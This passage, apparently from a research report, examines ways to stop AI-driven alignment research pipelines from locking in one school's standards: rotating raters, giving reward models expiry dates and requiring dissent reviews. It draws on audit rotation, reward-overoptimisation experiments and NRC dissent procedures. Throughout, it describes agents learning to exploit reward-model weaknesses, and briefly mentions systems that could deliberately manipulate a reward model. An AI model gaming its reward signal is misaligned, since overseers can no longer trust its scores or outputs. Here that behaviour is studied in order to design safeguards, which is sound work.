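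These findings are compatible with Horton and colleagues' results. Federsel measured what auditors paid attention to, and a new team can look in new places without finding anything important. Changing firms seems to reliably change what auditors pay attention to, but whether this produces better accounts is still uncertain. In a review, ICAS, a Scottish professional body for accountants, also judged the evidence on firm rotation and audit quality inconclusive.

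### Familiarity and lost knowledge

Supporters of rotation argue that long service makes auditors too trusting and too predictable. Managers who know what the auditor checked last year can hide problems elsewhere. An audit firm that cannot keep the client also has less reason to give way in a dispute, and it knows that its successor will look at its work.

Opponents reply that auditors find errors because they understand the company, and that rotation discards this knowledge just as it becomes useful. They also worry that effort and quality will fall in an auditor's final years. About 59% of the accounting firms in GAO's main survey said they would probably move their best staff to other clients as a term ended. In Italy, however, Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio found no drop in effort or quality by outgoing auditors, so the firms' forecast may have been too pessimistic.

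The argument that rotation loses knowledge of the client is strongest when each client is complicated and unique, as large companies are. A rater of research papers needs knowledge of the field more than knowledge of any one author, and can bring much of it to a new assignment. Early mistakes may therefore be less of a problem in a pipeline than in an audit, although the hours spent training new raters would still reduce the pipeline's output.

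### When the replacements learned from the same papers

Some raters will be attached to what they judge, and rotation is designed to weaken that attachment. A rater who has praised sparse circuits for three years has a reputation to protect, and a paid rater may want the contract renewed. A fixed, nonrenewable term would help with both problems.

Lock-in doesn't require any attachment, though, and replacement raters may have learned their standards from the same papers as the people they replace. Some people GAO interviewed raised a similar concern about auditing. They thought the four largest firms had come to work so similarly that a new one offered less of a fresh look than before.

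Rotation could even speed up lock-in. Suppose 70% of a field's researchers are pragmatists when a pipeline starts, and 90% are five years later because students have learned the field from the pipeline's papers. If the original panel of ten raters kept their views, about seven would still be pragmatists, whereas a new panel drawn at random would include about nine. Later Chatbot Arena voters likewise arrived with harsher standards than earlier ones.

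Rotation has a similar problem in Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in. In the example with 40 raters, nearly all of each rater's confidence eventually came from the AI system's reports. A newcomer who read the latest report on arrival would be almost as confident as the existing raters after making a single measurement. Replacing raters would leave the feedback loop intact and discard the departing raters' measurements.

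Newcomers would help if they spent part of their term away from the pipeline's output. Suppose each of the 40 raters served two years and spent the first year judging only work from outside the pipeline. At any time, 20 would be shielded and 20 exposed, the same split that kept the earlier example below the lock-in threshold. The theorem assumes fixed membership, so this is only a rough guide.

A team could also reserve seats for different schools, such as five for ambitious and five for pragmatic interpretability researchers. Inviting outsiders to apply may not be enough. EU rules stop companies from shutting smaller audit firms out of tenders, but de Jong and colleagues concluded that the reform had not yet met its aims for the audit market. However, reserved seats would keep a school on the panel even after good evidence had counted against it. The team could let each school's share of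 seats change only in response to results from outside the loop, such as failed replications.

### Staggered terms and shared papers

EU law requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff one person at a time, so that the team keeps some of its knowledge. Federsel suggests this may be one reason partner changes have so little effect on what auditors examine. A newcomer to an established team may learn its habits.

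Suppose a panel has 12 raters who each serve three years and need one year to become fully competent. Replacing all 12 at once leaves the whole panel inexperienced for one year in every three, while replacing one each quarter means four are always inexperienced. Total inexperience is the same, but the staggered panel always has members who remember why it made earlier decisions. But a single newcomer has little influence. If the other 11 raters give a paper 7 and the newcomer gives it 3, the average falls only to about 6.7.

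The team should therefore record newcomers' judgments separately and have old and new raters score the same papers. *Audit firm retendering and rotation* (Tapestry Networks, 2014), a summary of a discussion among European audit committee members, advises letting the outgoing and incoming audit firms overlap so that knowledge passes between them. For raters, the overlap would also show whether the two groups apply different standards.

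Suppose the existing raters and the newcomers both compare matched pairs of papers, one from each school, and the existing raters choose the ambitious paper 70% of the time and the newcomers 50%. The team would need about 93 independent choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and somewhat more in practice because choices by the same person are not fully independent. One newcomer would have to judge all 93 pairs, but four could judge 24 each. Replacing four of the 12 raters once a year would therefore keep most of the panel's experience and still give the team a usable comparison.

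The newcomers should make these choices before they discuss papers with the existing raters or read any record of past decisions. EU law requires an outgoing audit firm to give its successor access to earlier reports, and a similar file would keep most of its value in research. But if the file explained why the panel favours sparse circuits, the newcomers could adopt the standard they are supposed to check.

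After the first round, the team could give the newcomers the accumulated evidence, including failed replications, and ask them to judge a fresh set of pairs. If their preference for ambitious papers rose from 50% to 70%, the existing raters had probably learned something from that evidence. If it stayed at 50%, the team would have reason to suspect the existing raters' preference had another source.

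To turn the schedule into a circuit breaker, the team would stop training agents on new ratings whenever the two groups differed by more than an agreed margin. Training would resume once the team had explained the gap using evidence from outside the loop or had replaced more of the panel. Even then, the departed raters' scores would remain in the reward model's training data, and the agents would keep optimising for the old panel's standards until someone retrained or retired the model.

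## Giving reward models an expiry date: experiments with repeated retraining

A sunset clause retires a reward model that nobody has renewed, even if the team has not noticed a problem.

Reward models become less reliable because agents learn to exploit their weaknesses and because the ratings they were trained on go out of date. A model trained on January's ratings would keep scoring the sparse-circuit paper as raters did in January, even after independent tests had confirmed the hidden fault that the paper's method found. Exploitation grows as agents train, however recent the ratings are, whereas ratings can go out of date even when no agents are training.

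### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how exploitation develops. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised language models against the smaller models and treated the large one's scores as the true reward.

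To measure how far training had moved a language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average logarithm of how much likelier the trained model is than the starting model to write the answers it now writes. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly exploitation erodes it. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true reward peaks at d = 2.72, with a value of 1.36. At d = 7.39 it is back to zero, so the trained model is no better than the one it started from. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising throughout.

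Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. The size of the language model mattered less, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. *Direct alignment* methods, which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the same formula fitted these methods.

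These experiments used older models, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curve may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. The stand-in rater was also right by definition, so the curve doesn't account for the errors raters make in research, where they sometimes approve papers that only look sound.

### Expiry by date, by distance or by alarm

A date is the easiest limit to enforce, but it is a weak guide to how far agents have exploited the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Suppose a reward model expires after six months and training raises d by 0.5 a month. At expiry, d is 3 and the true reward is 1.35, almost at its peak. If new hardware doubles the pace of training, d is 6 at expiry and the true reward has fallen to 0.62. If the agents are idle instead, d stays the same while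 the field changes, so only the date would retire the model.

A limit on distance tracks how far training has moved the model. True reward stays within 4% of its peak from d = 2 to d = 3.5, so a team loses little by stopping early. Locating the peak is difficult because estimating α and β requires fresh human ratings. Picking the best of many answers produces far less KL divergence than reinforcement learning for the same improvement, so each method needs its own limit.

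Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the limit should change with the number of ratings. Let K be the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the improvement over the starting model can be at most

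σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, further training cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful value of K by only about 0.7, however many the team starts with. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward.

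The theorem assumes that the quality of each answer is independent, and that whoever chose the pairs to compare knew nothing about their quality. Agents trained on earlier ratings violate the second assumption, because those ratings have shaped what they write. The ceiling therefore does not apply to fresh ratings of the agents' latest papers, which may be more useful than extra ratings at the start.

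An alarm could also end a reward model's term. Anchor sets cannot detect exploitation of a frozen reward model, so the team would need to compare the model's predictions with human ratings of a sample of current papers. Waiting for the human scores to fall would be slow, since with the example values they do not drop 10% from their peak until d is about 4. A widening gap between predicted and human scores should appear sooner.

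Each rule misses something, so a sensible clause would use all three and retire the model at whichever limit comes first.

### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a team replaced the reward model several times along the way. If k models in turn each cover an equal share of the distance, the formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the same example values, the true reward at d = 7.39 is zero with one reward model and 5.1 with four used in succession. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. The researchers left both assumptions for others to test.

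Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating that feedback. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer to each. A smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main tests, learned from those choices. The language model then trained against the smaller reward model for 6,000 steps, with checks every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not seen. Most results combine eight runs.

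The study compared several ways of carrying work over from one round to the next.

| Decision at each round | Options | Outcome by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Which ratings train the new reward model | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all ratings so far | All ratings worked best |
| Which reward model the agent trains against | The latest, the average score of all models, the lowest score from any model, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
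| Where the agent restarts | The original model, the previous round's agent, or a blend of earlier versions | The original model was most robust |

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences under all three ways of combining the ratings, as long as the agent had restarted from the original model. Using all the ratings gave the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after four.

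The choice of which model to restart from mattered most. When the agent continued from its previous version, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. An agent that used the same sampling of ratings but restarted from the original model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to answers becoming less varied after long training, which would leave few differences for a new reward model to judge. Blending the weights of earlier versions improved results steadily on average, but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

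Retiring a reward model while keeping the agents it trained could therefore preserve much of the damage. Going back to the original model, however, throws away earlier training and limits how far the agent can move from its starting point. It also rules out the large gain in Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that distance accumulates from round to round. After a restart, d is zero again, so any benefit has to come from a better reward model. If new ratings lowered β from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the peak true reward would rise from 1.36 to 1.79.

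Reusing all the ratings worked well partly because the simulated rater's preferences never changed. Suppose real raters prefer a pragmatic paper to an ambitious one 70% of the time in each of three rounds, but new evidence reduces this to 30% in the fourth. Pooling the four rounds gives 60%, so the new reward model would still score the pragmatic paper higher. A team could remove only the old ratings that outside results had overturned, but the experiment did not test this.

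### Fresh ratings from influenced raters

The main objection to an expiry date is that the replacement model needs new ratings, and raters who have read the pipeline's papers may reproduce the old model's standards. The team might then trust those standards more because the ratings were recent.

Retraining can go wrong even if the raters' judgment is sound. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied agents whose outputs determine what the next reward model learns from. An agent that finds a weakness in the reward model produces more outputs that exploit it, and training on those outputs can preserve the weakness in the next model. The researchers call this "alignment collapse". They derive a correction that makes the agent account for its effect on the next reward model, but the derivation assumes that the reward model always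 has a single best fit to its data. They acknowledge that large neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption.

In a small simulation, an agent without the correction first moved towards the true optimum and then drifted away, even though the labels came directly from the true values. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent those values. The researchers also tried the correction on a language model with 1 billion parameters. A version that consulted the simulated rater beat ordinary retraining in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. The practical version, which doesn't need access to the rater, won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since the difference would fall just short of significance at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test.

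If raters' preferences also follow the output, Wei and colleagues' lock-in result suggests that renewing a reward model could repeat an early advantage. Fixed reference data can prevent this, but their experiments show that its composition matters. They wanted each of four image classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When an even mix of all ten classes made up half of every training batch, the four classes ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. A mix designed to protect them kept them at 8.4% to 11.3% while making up only a third of each batch, for a similar total cost. By analogy, a team renewing a reward model might do better to carry forward comparisons chosen to represent a threatened school than a larger random sample of old ratings.

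Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from a different assumption. In his model, each outcome combines a stable part, which does not depend on the current model, with the current model's influence. If f* is the stable signal and f is the current model's prediction, retraining produces

new prediction = (α × f* + β × f) / (1 + δ)

Here α is the strength of the stable signal and β is the strength of the model's influence (they are unrelated to the α and β in the overoptimisation curve). The team chooses δ, which shrinks the predictions. Hardt proves that, however strong the model's influence is, repeated retraining recovers the stable signal's ranking if δ is large enough.

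Suppose a rater's score is 10% the paper's real quality and 90% the reward model's current score. A pragmatic paper deserves a 6 and an ambitious one a 4, but the reward model starts by giving them 2 and 8. With δ at zero, one retraining changes the scores to 2.4 and 7.6. The pragmatic paper overtakes the ambitious one on the fourteenth retraining, which would take seven years at two retrainings a year. Meanwhile, the agents would keep writing ambitious papers, and people who might have defended the pragmatic school could leave the field.

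The result also depends on the reward model having equal influence on ratings of both schools. If its influence were 0.95 for ambitious papers and 0.9 for pragmatic ones, with the same stable parts of 0.4 and 0.6, the ratings in Hardt's equations would settle at 8 for the ambitious paper and 6 for the pragmatic one, and further retraining would never correct the order. Raters might well be easier to influence when they rate papers from the school they read most often.

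Retraining would also preserve any prejudice that raters shared before the pipeline began, because it would be part of f*.

Wei and colleagues' simulated users keep moving towards whatever the model produces, while Hardt assumes that part of each outcome always stays independent of the model. Whether repeated expiry eventually corrects an error or repeats it depends on which assumption better describes research raters. The answer may differ between crisp tasks, such as checking proofs, and fuzzy ones.

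Hardt's analysis of language models trained partly on their own text also complicates the advice to keep all old ratings. Suppose half of each round's new data comes from people and half from the current model. If each model learns only from the latest mixture, the error inherited from the first model halves every round, and about 0.1% of it remains after ten rounds. If the team instead keeps all the data, and the first dataset was the same size as each round's additions, about 34% remains. Wolf and colleagues got better results by keeping old data because their old labels were as reliable as the new ones. When earlier versions of the system have influenced the old labels, keeping them slows recovery.

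More human judgment can make matters worse when pipelines learn from each other. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on real data, their own output and each other's output, with people selecting some of the generated material. When people selected a larger share of the generated material used to train one model, either model could end up matching its users' preferences less well in the long run. The proof assumes fixed preferences and a well-behaved training loss. Two research pipelines with raters from rival schools of thought could affect each other similarly, so a team may need to check where its training papers came from before it renews a reward model.

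### Restoring an older reward model

A team that distrusts its recent ratings could restore the reward model it used before the trouble began. This is quick and needs no new raters. It removes the influence of any standard the raters absorbed afterwards, but also of anything they legitimately learned.

Restoring an earlier reward model does not make it accurate on current papers. The agents may have learned to exploit it the first time, and it was not trained on the kinds of paper they write now. The team would also have to restart the agents, whose training would then follow the same overoptimisation curve as before. Training would have to stop before the peak seen in the first run.

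The nearest experimental evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues' tests of combining old and new reward models. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores did not clearly improve on using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better and came close to retraining on all the ratings. The researchers did not bring back an old model on its own in any of these tests.

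If the pipeline used the lowest score from models trained in different periods, a paper could do well only if every model scored it highly. That would limit a sudden swing towards one school, but it would also hold back an approach that had recently proved itself. An old model may therefore be more useful for comparison. If the January and December models differ mainly in how they score ambitious papers, the team knows which ratings to examine. In an emergency, the team could also use the old model temporarily while people who have not read the pipeline's output supply new ratings.

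### Who lets the model lapse?

Developers already replace reward models. Wolf and colleagues trace iterated retraining to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who restarted the agent from the same supervised model each time. If a new reward model is late, a retraining schedule lets developers keep using the old one, whereas a sunset clause stops training.

US states have long used such clauses in government. Texas created its Sunset Advisory Commission in 1977 to review state agencies, which close unless the legislature renews them. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since then. Lawmakers abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equivalent to 7% of the reviews, and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their work. The commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007) reports that lawmakers continued 14 agencies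 that year, abolished one, and closed another but transferred its functions.

By the commission's own estimates, the process has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, and has returned $17 for every dollar of the commission's funding since 1985. Those figures imply that the commission has received at most about $65 million in that time, not counting the hours that agencies and legislators spent on reviews. The low closure rate could mean that most agencies deserved to continue or that renewal had become routine, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

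Renewal is hard to refuse when many people depend on what is about to expire. After the bill to renew the Texas transport department failed in 2009, legislators had to hold a special session to keep the department running, according to the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which advocates smaller government, complains that special interests have used the renewal process to expand government, and it wants to repeal what it calls the "must pass" provision.

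A pipeline whose agents all depend on one reward model would face the same pressure, so the team needs a tolerable alternative ready before the expiry date. Texas gives an abolished agency up to a year to wind down (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Sunset in Texas*, 2025). Similarly, agents could finish experiments already under way, but not train on the expired model, while people selected papers by hand.

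Renewal should depend on a test that the model can fail. For example, people who have not read the pipeline's output could compare pairs of current papers, and the team could check how often the reward model agrees with them. If it agreed 70% of the time when new, the team would need about 170 comparisons for each school to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Someone who does not rely on the agents' output should decide whether to renew the model.

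Even this test would usually cost much less than replacing the model. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although Wolf and colleagues made progress with batches of 1,000. A team would therefore usually have a financial reason to renew. A limit of, say, two renewals would eventually force the team to collect new ratings and restart the agents, however well the old model had done on its last test.

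## Requiring a dissenting review: the US nuclear regulator's procedure and experiments on devil's advocates

In a locked-in field, the people who decide whether to renew a reward model would probably all agree that it is sound, so a dissent review requires someone to argue that it is not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has had formal procedures for dissent since at least the 1990s. These procedures protect employees who already disagree with a decision but do not assign anyone to disagree. Psychologists have studied assigned dissent, mostly in laboratories.

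### How the regulator handles dissent

An NRC employee or contractor who thinks the agency has taken a wrong technical, legal or policy position can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). Under the NRC (2023) rules, commissioners and certain political or confidential appointees are not eligible. Submitters normally have to discuss the problem with managers first. They then explain in writing why they disagree and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. Someone who fears exposure can file through a manager who keeps their name confidential.

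A panel, usually of three specialists, reviews the case. One member comes from a list that the submitter can supply. No member should have authority over the submitter, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel agrees with the submitter on a summary of the issues, examines records, interviews people and writes a report. The report does not bind the deciding manager, who normally runs the office that issued the disputed document.

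Employees unhappy with the result can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners, but contractors cannot appeal. Managers must not let a DPO count against anyone in a performance appraisal, and staff who retaliate can face discipline. Submitters can work on their case during office hours, but they must still carry out the decision they opposed.

The 2023 rules set these targets:

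| Stage | Target (business days) |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Set up the panel | 10 |
| Panel writes its report | 75 |
| Manager decides | 30 |
| **Total** | **135** |
| Submitter files an appeal | 15 |
| Agency decides the appeal | 77 |

A case that went to appeal could therefore take 227 business days, or about 45 weeks, without missing a target.

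A review of staff dissent can be too slow to affect the decision. Lochbaum's *NRC's Decision Making* (2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, describes a case in which an emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one working generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62, and staff filed differing professional opinions (DPOs) against the approvals. The DPO programme's 2004 rules, revised after critical reviews, set a 120-day time frame. A panel working to that timetable could finish long after the reactor had stopped relying on one generator.

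In March 2026, the agency cut its target time for a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance for safety, and staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until it is finished. The agency tried the new approach on two cases in its non-concurrence process, which handles objections to draft documents. Those cases took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 before. They don't show whether reviewers still find the errors they would have found with more time.

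### Few cases, and no measure of better decisions

Staff filed 28 DPOs between 2004 and 2014, according to NRC (2014). One was withdrawn, 24 reached a decision, and the other three were presumably still open. DPOs and non-concurrences together now number about ten a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions.

The low numbers could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they keep quiet. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found long-standing weaknesses. Staff did not regard the programme as an effective way to resolve differences, and saw retaliation as a consequence of using it. By 2014, the agency considered the process sound, and 15% of employees in its survey said they would be unwilling to use it. But that 15% may include the people with the most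 serious objections, and it is easier to tell a survey that you would use the process than to file a case.

The number of completed cases also does not show how often a dissent changed a decision. Panels have sometimes agreed with the dissenter, but their agreement does not oblige the manager to reverse the decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two cases in which the panel agreed. In one, the dissenter argued that the NRC had wrongly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia plant, and in the other, that it had penalised the operator of the Cooper plant for things that broke no rule.

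The most detailed official assessment, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outside organisations. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the others. Interviewees largely agreed that case numbers were no guide to effectiveness, because they could rise or fall for good or bad reasons. They also agreed that the agency would keep the programmes even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing.

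That may be a good reason for a public agency to protect dissent, but a circuit breaker must be able to change what happens. Harrison compared the NRC with other organisations and found that NASA, the air traffic arm of the Federal Aviation Administration and the drug review centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also used only staff surveys to evaluate their dissent programmes. Such surveys can measure whether people feel able to speak, but not whether decisions improved.

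### Experiments with assigned dissent

A differing professional opinion (DPO) depends on someone who already disagrees, and a locked-in field may have no one who does. Organisations can instead appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to criticise a proposal whether or not they believe the criticism.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy. In the basic comparison, some participants received only an expert's recommendation, while others also received a critique of its assumptions. The critique led to better decisions than the recommendation alone. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also offers a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Most of the experiments used short tasks whose answers the experimenters could score, so the tasks were closer to crisp research questions than to fuzzy ones.

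In two studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. In one, groups that faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups that faced a devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view. In the other, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their original view. The studies measured what people thought of, not whether they reached a correct decision.

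Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar difference in 2002 when they studied how groups choose what to read. Groups whose members agree tend to pick material that supports their preference. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

A 2006 experiment from the same research programme tested whether disagreement also leads to correct decisions. Each of 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, and could identify the best one only by combining information that different members held. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences succeeded significantly more often, even when none of those preferences was right, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. A rival school could therefore improve a pipeline's decisions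 even if its own approach were mistaken.

These results are compatible, because assigned criticism can be better than none and still be a poor substitute for real disagreement. Schwenk mainly compared assigned criticism with no criticism, whereas Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt compared assigned criticism with real disagreement.

### When dissent becomes a ritual

Supporters of assigned dissent can point out that nobody has to risk their career by objecting, and that the review happens even when everyone is confident, which is when a mistake is easiest to miss. Assigning the review also gives someone time to look for problems that people busy with other work would not look for.

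The objection to requiring dissent is that colleagues can dismiss the criticism because they know the critic had to object. A team that has listened to it may also feel more confident without having changed anything. The critic has little reason to raise difficult objections, and one who works for the pipeline and wants to be asked again could choose objections that are easy to answer. Nemeth found that people defended their original view more after hearing a role-player, which suggests that required dissent could do harm as well as waste time.

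Both arguments are plausible, and which applies probably depends on whether the critic can collect new data. An objection that leads to an experiment can change the evidence even if nobody finds it persuasive, whereas a speech at the end of a meeting has to persuade people who have already made up their minds. The laboratory studies mostly tested arguments alone, so they provide little evidence about critics who can run experiments.

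### Could an AI write the dissent?

An AI system could write a critique of every decision at little expense, and it has no career to protect. But it may have learned to overlook the same things as the agents it criticises.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied one part of this problem in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the question each paper addressed, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. They then sent authors five of the AI hypotheses about their paper. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who rated each hypothesis on its novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it.

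The researchers also trained a classifier to find null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference. Scientists rarely proposed these, and every model proposed them even less often, including two systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models learned from a literature in which failed experiments seldom appear. The shortage of null results in that literature may be getting worse. In medicine and social science, the share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT. The timing suggests that ChatGPT may have contributed, though other changes in publishing could have too.

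The models were prompted to propose hypotheses, not to criticize. The study therefore shows that they seldom propose "no effect" without being told to, but not that they would fail if told to argue that a result was false. Anyone who wants a model in a pipeline to dissent should at least tell it to explicitly.

Scoring is a more serious weakness. When three LLM judges rated the same hypotheses as the scientists, no correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. The judges gave most ideas scores slightly above the middle of a nine-point scale, and telling them to use extreme scores increased the spread by only 0.33 points. A dissenting model that gives every paper a 6 provides no useful warning. People can check its specific objections, so these would be more useful than its overall verdict.

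Bao and colleagues also trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. It predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher better than the strongest existing reward model did:

| Rating | Best existing reward model (%) | Trained on biologists' ratings (%) | Trained on social scientists' ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 49 | 69 | 64 |
| Feasibility | 53 | 62 | 62 |
| Probability of being true | 55 | 67 | 67 |

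For comparison, two peer reviewers comparing the same pair of conference papers preferred the same one 61.0% of the time. That figure comes from different people judging complete papers, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model could do on these hypotheses.

Such a model could still make a poor dissenter, because scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own. The researchers measured resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts have the same position in the model's representation of meaning. An increase of 0.1 went with a rise of about 0.34 points in rated probability and a fall of about 0.32 in rated novelty. Some familiar ideas may be more likely to be true, but a model that learned to predict these ratings could also learn to rate a hypothesis lower because it came from another school of thought.

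Using a different company's model might not help much. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company had more similar ideas than models from different companies. Models that reason at length before answering proposed more varied hypotheses, so they are a better choice. In Bao and colleagues' simulation of a whole field, extra studies could not average out the errors that all AI-assisted studies shared. Similarly, if ten AI reviewers all missed the same flaw, their agreement would tell us little more than one review.

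Other experiments suggest that AI critics can help people who have a way to check them. In a 2024 study by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, a language model that argued against another AI system's recommendation showed some potential to help groups rely on that system more appropriately. In another 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues assigned two language models to defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judge could not read. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine, but a quotation can seldom settle a fuzzy question in alignment research.

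For now, the most sensible use of AI in a dissent review is to assist a human reviewer. It could search thousands of experimental logs for failed runs or results that the paper left out, and the reviewer could check what it found. If agents from the pipeline wrote the whole dissent, it would come from the same feedback loop it is meant to check.

### A dissent review for a research pipeline

A dissenting review should be required only for decisions that are hard to reverse or that affect many later papers. If every paper needed one, reviewers would soon run out of time and start repeating stock objections. The decisions covered could include renewing a reward model, ending work on an approach, and changing any school's share of the agents' research by more than 10 percentage points. The team should settle this list in advance. The NRC's new screening tool saves time by ranking dissents by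 importance, but in a pipeline the favoured school would probably judge importance by the standards under dispute.

The reviewer should come from a rival school of thought, because the experiments favour sincere dissent over role-play. The methods for reserving places on a rating panel could help find such a reviewer. The NRC's practice of taking one panel member from the dissenter's list is also worth copying, since it stops the people who made the decision from choosing all their critics. The reviewer's pay and future work should not depend on the team whose decision they review.

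Reviewers also need the raw results, including failed runs, abandoned experiments and papers that the reward model rejected. Suppose the team wants to stop work on sparse circuits because the last 12 papers found nothing useful for safety. Reviewers might find in the logs that the agents ran 60 experiments and that the reward model selected those 12 papers for their familiar style. They could not learn this from the papers alone.

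The reviewer would then write the strongest case against the decision and separately estimate how likely that case is to be right. Because the reviewer has to argue against the decision, the review happens even when nobody wants to object, and the separate estimate lets the reviewer admit that the case is weak. The decision-maker should reply in writing to each objection. Harrison reports that FDA managers who go against a recommendation must explain why in a memo. The NRC keeps its case files for 30 years, and a similar archive would let later researchers check whether rejected objections turned out to be correct.

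A written reply alone could become routine, so the reviewer needs some power over the outcome. One option is to let them either delay the decision for 15 working days or commission one experiment using a reserved budget. They should not have a permanent veto, because a school of thought that had lost on the evidence could use it to protect itself.

In the sparse-circuit example, the reviewer might propose hiding a fault in each of 20 models to test whether the method can find them. The team predicts that it will find 20% of the faults, and the reviewer predicts 60%. Before the test, they agree that the team will continue the research if the method finds at least 8. Assuming the method is equally likely to find each fault, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least 8 is about 3% if the team's prediction is right and about 98% if the reviewer's is. The test is therefore fair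 to both sides, and its result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the reviewer.

These rules make the review a circuit breaker. A decision on the list triggers the review and waits while the reviewer works. The team can proceed once it has replied and any commissioned experiment has finished. The experiment needs a deadline too, because a slow experiment would act as a veto. As under the NRC's rules, dissenters should need new evidence to reopen a settled question, but new evidence should include failed predictions by the winning side.

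The team would also need to check whether reviewers were still reading the files carefully. It could occasionally plant a flaw in a file, such as a mislabelled control group, and tell the reviewers about it after they had submitted their review. If they found 24 of 30 planted flaws in the first year and only 12 of 30 in the second, the reviews would probably have become a formality. This would test reviewers' attention without rewarding them for objecting to good decisions, as counting their wins would. The test could not show whether they would notice a flaw that every school shares.

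## Judges kept away from AI text: the ICML 2026 experiment

A dissenting reviewer who learned from the same papers as everyone else may share their blind spots. Several of the earlier safeguards therefore rely on the judgment of people who have not read the pipeline's output, for example to test a reward model before the team renews it.

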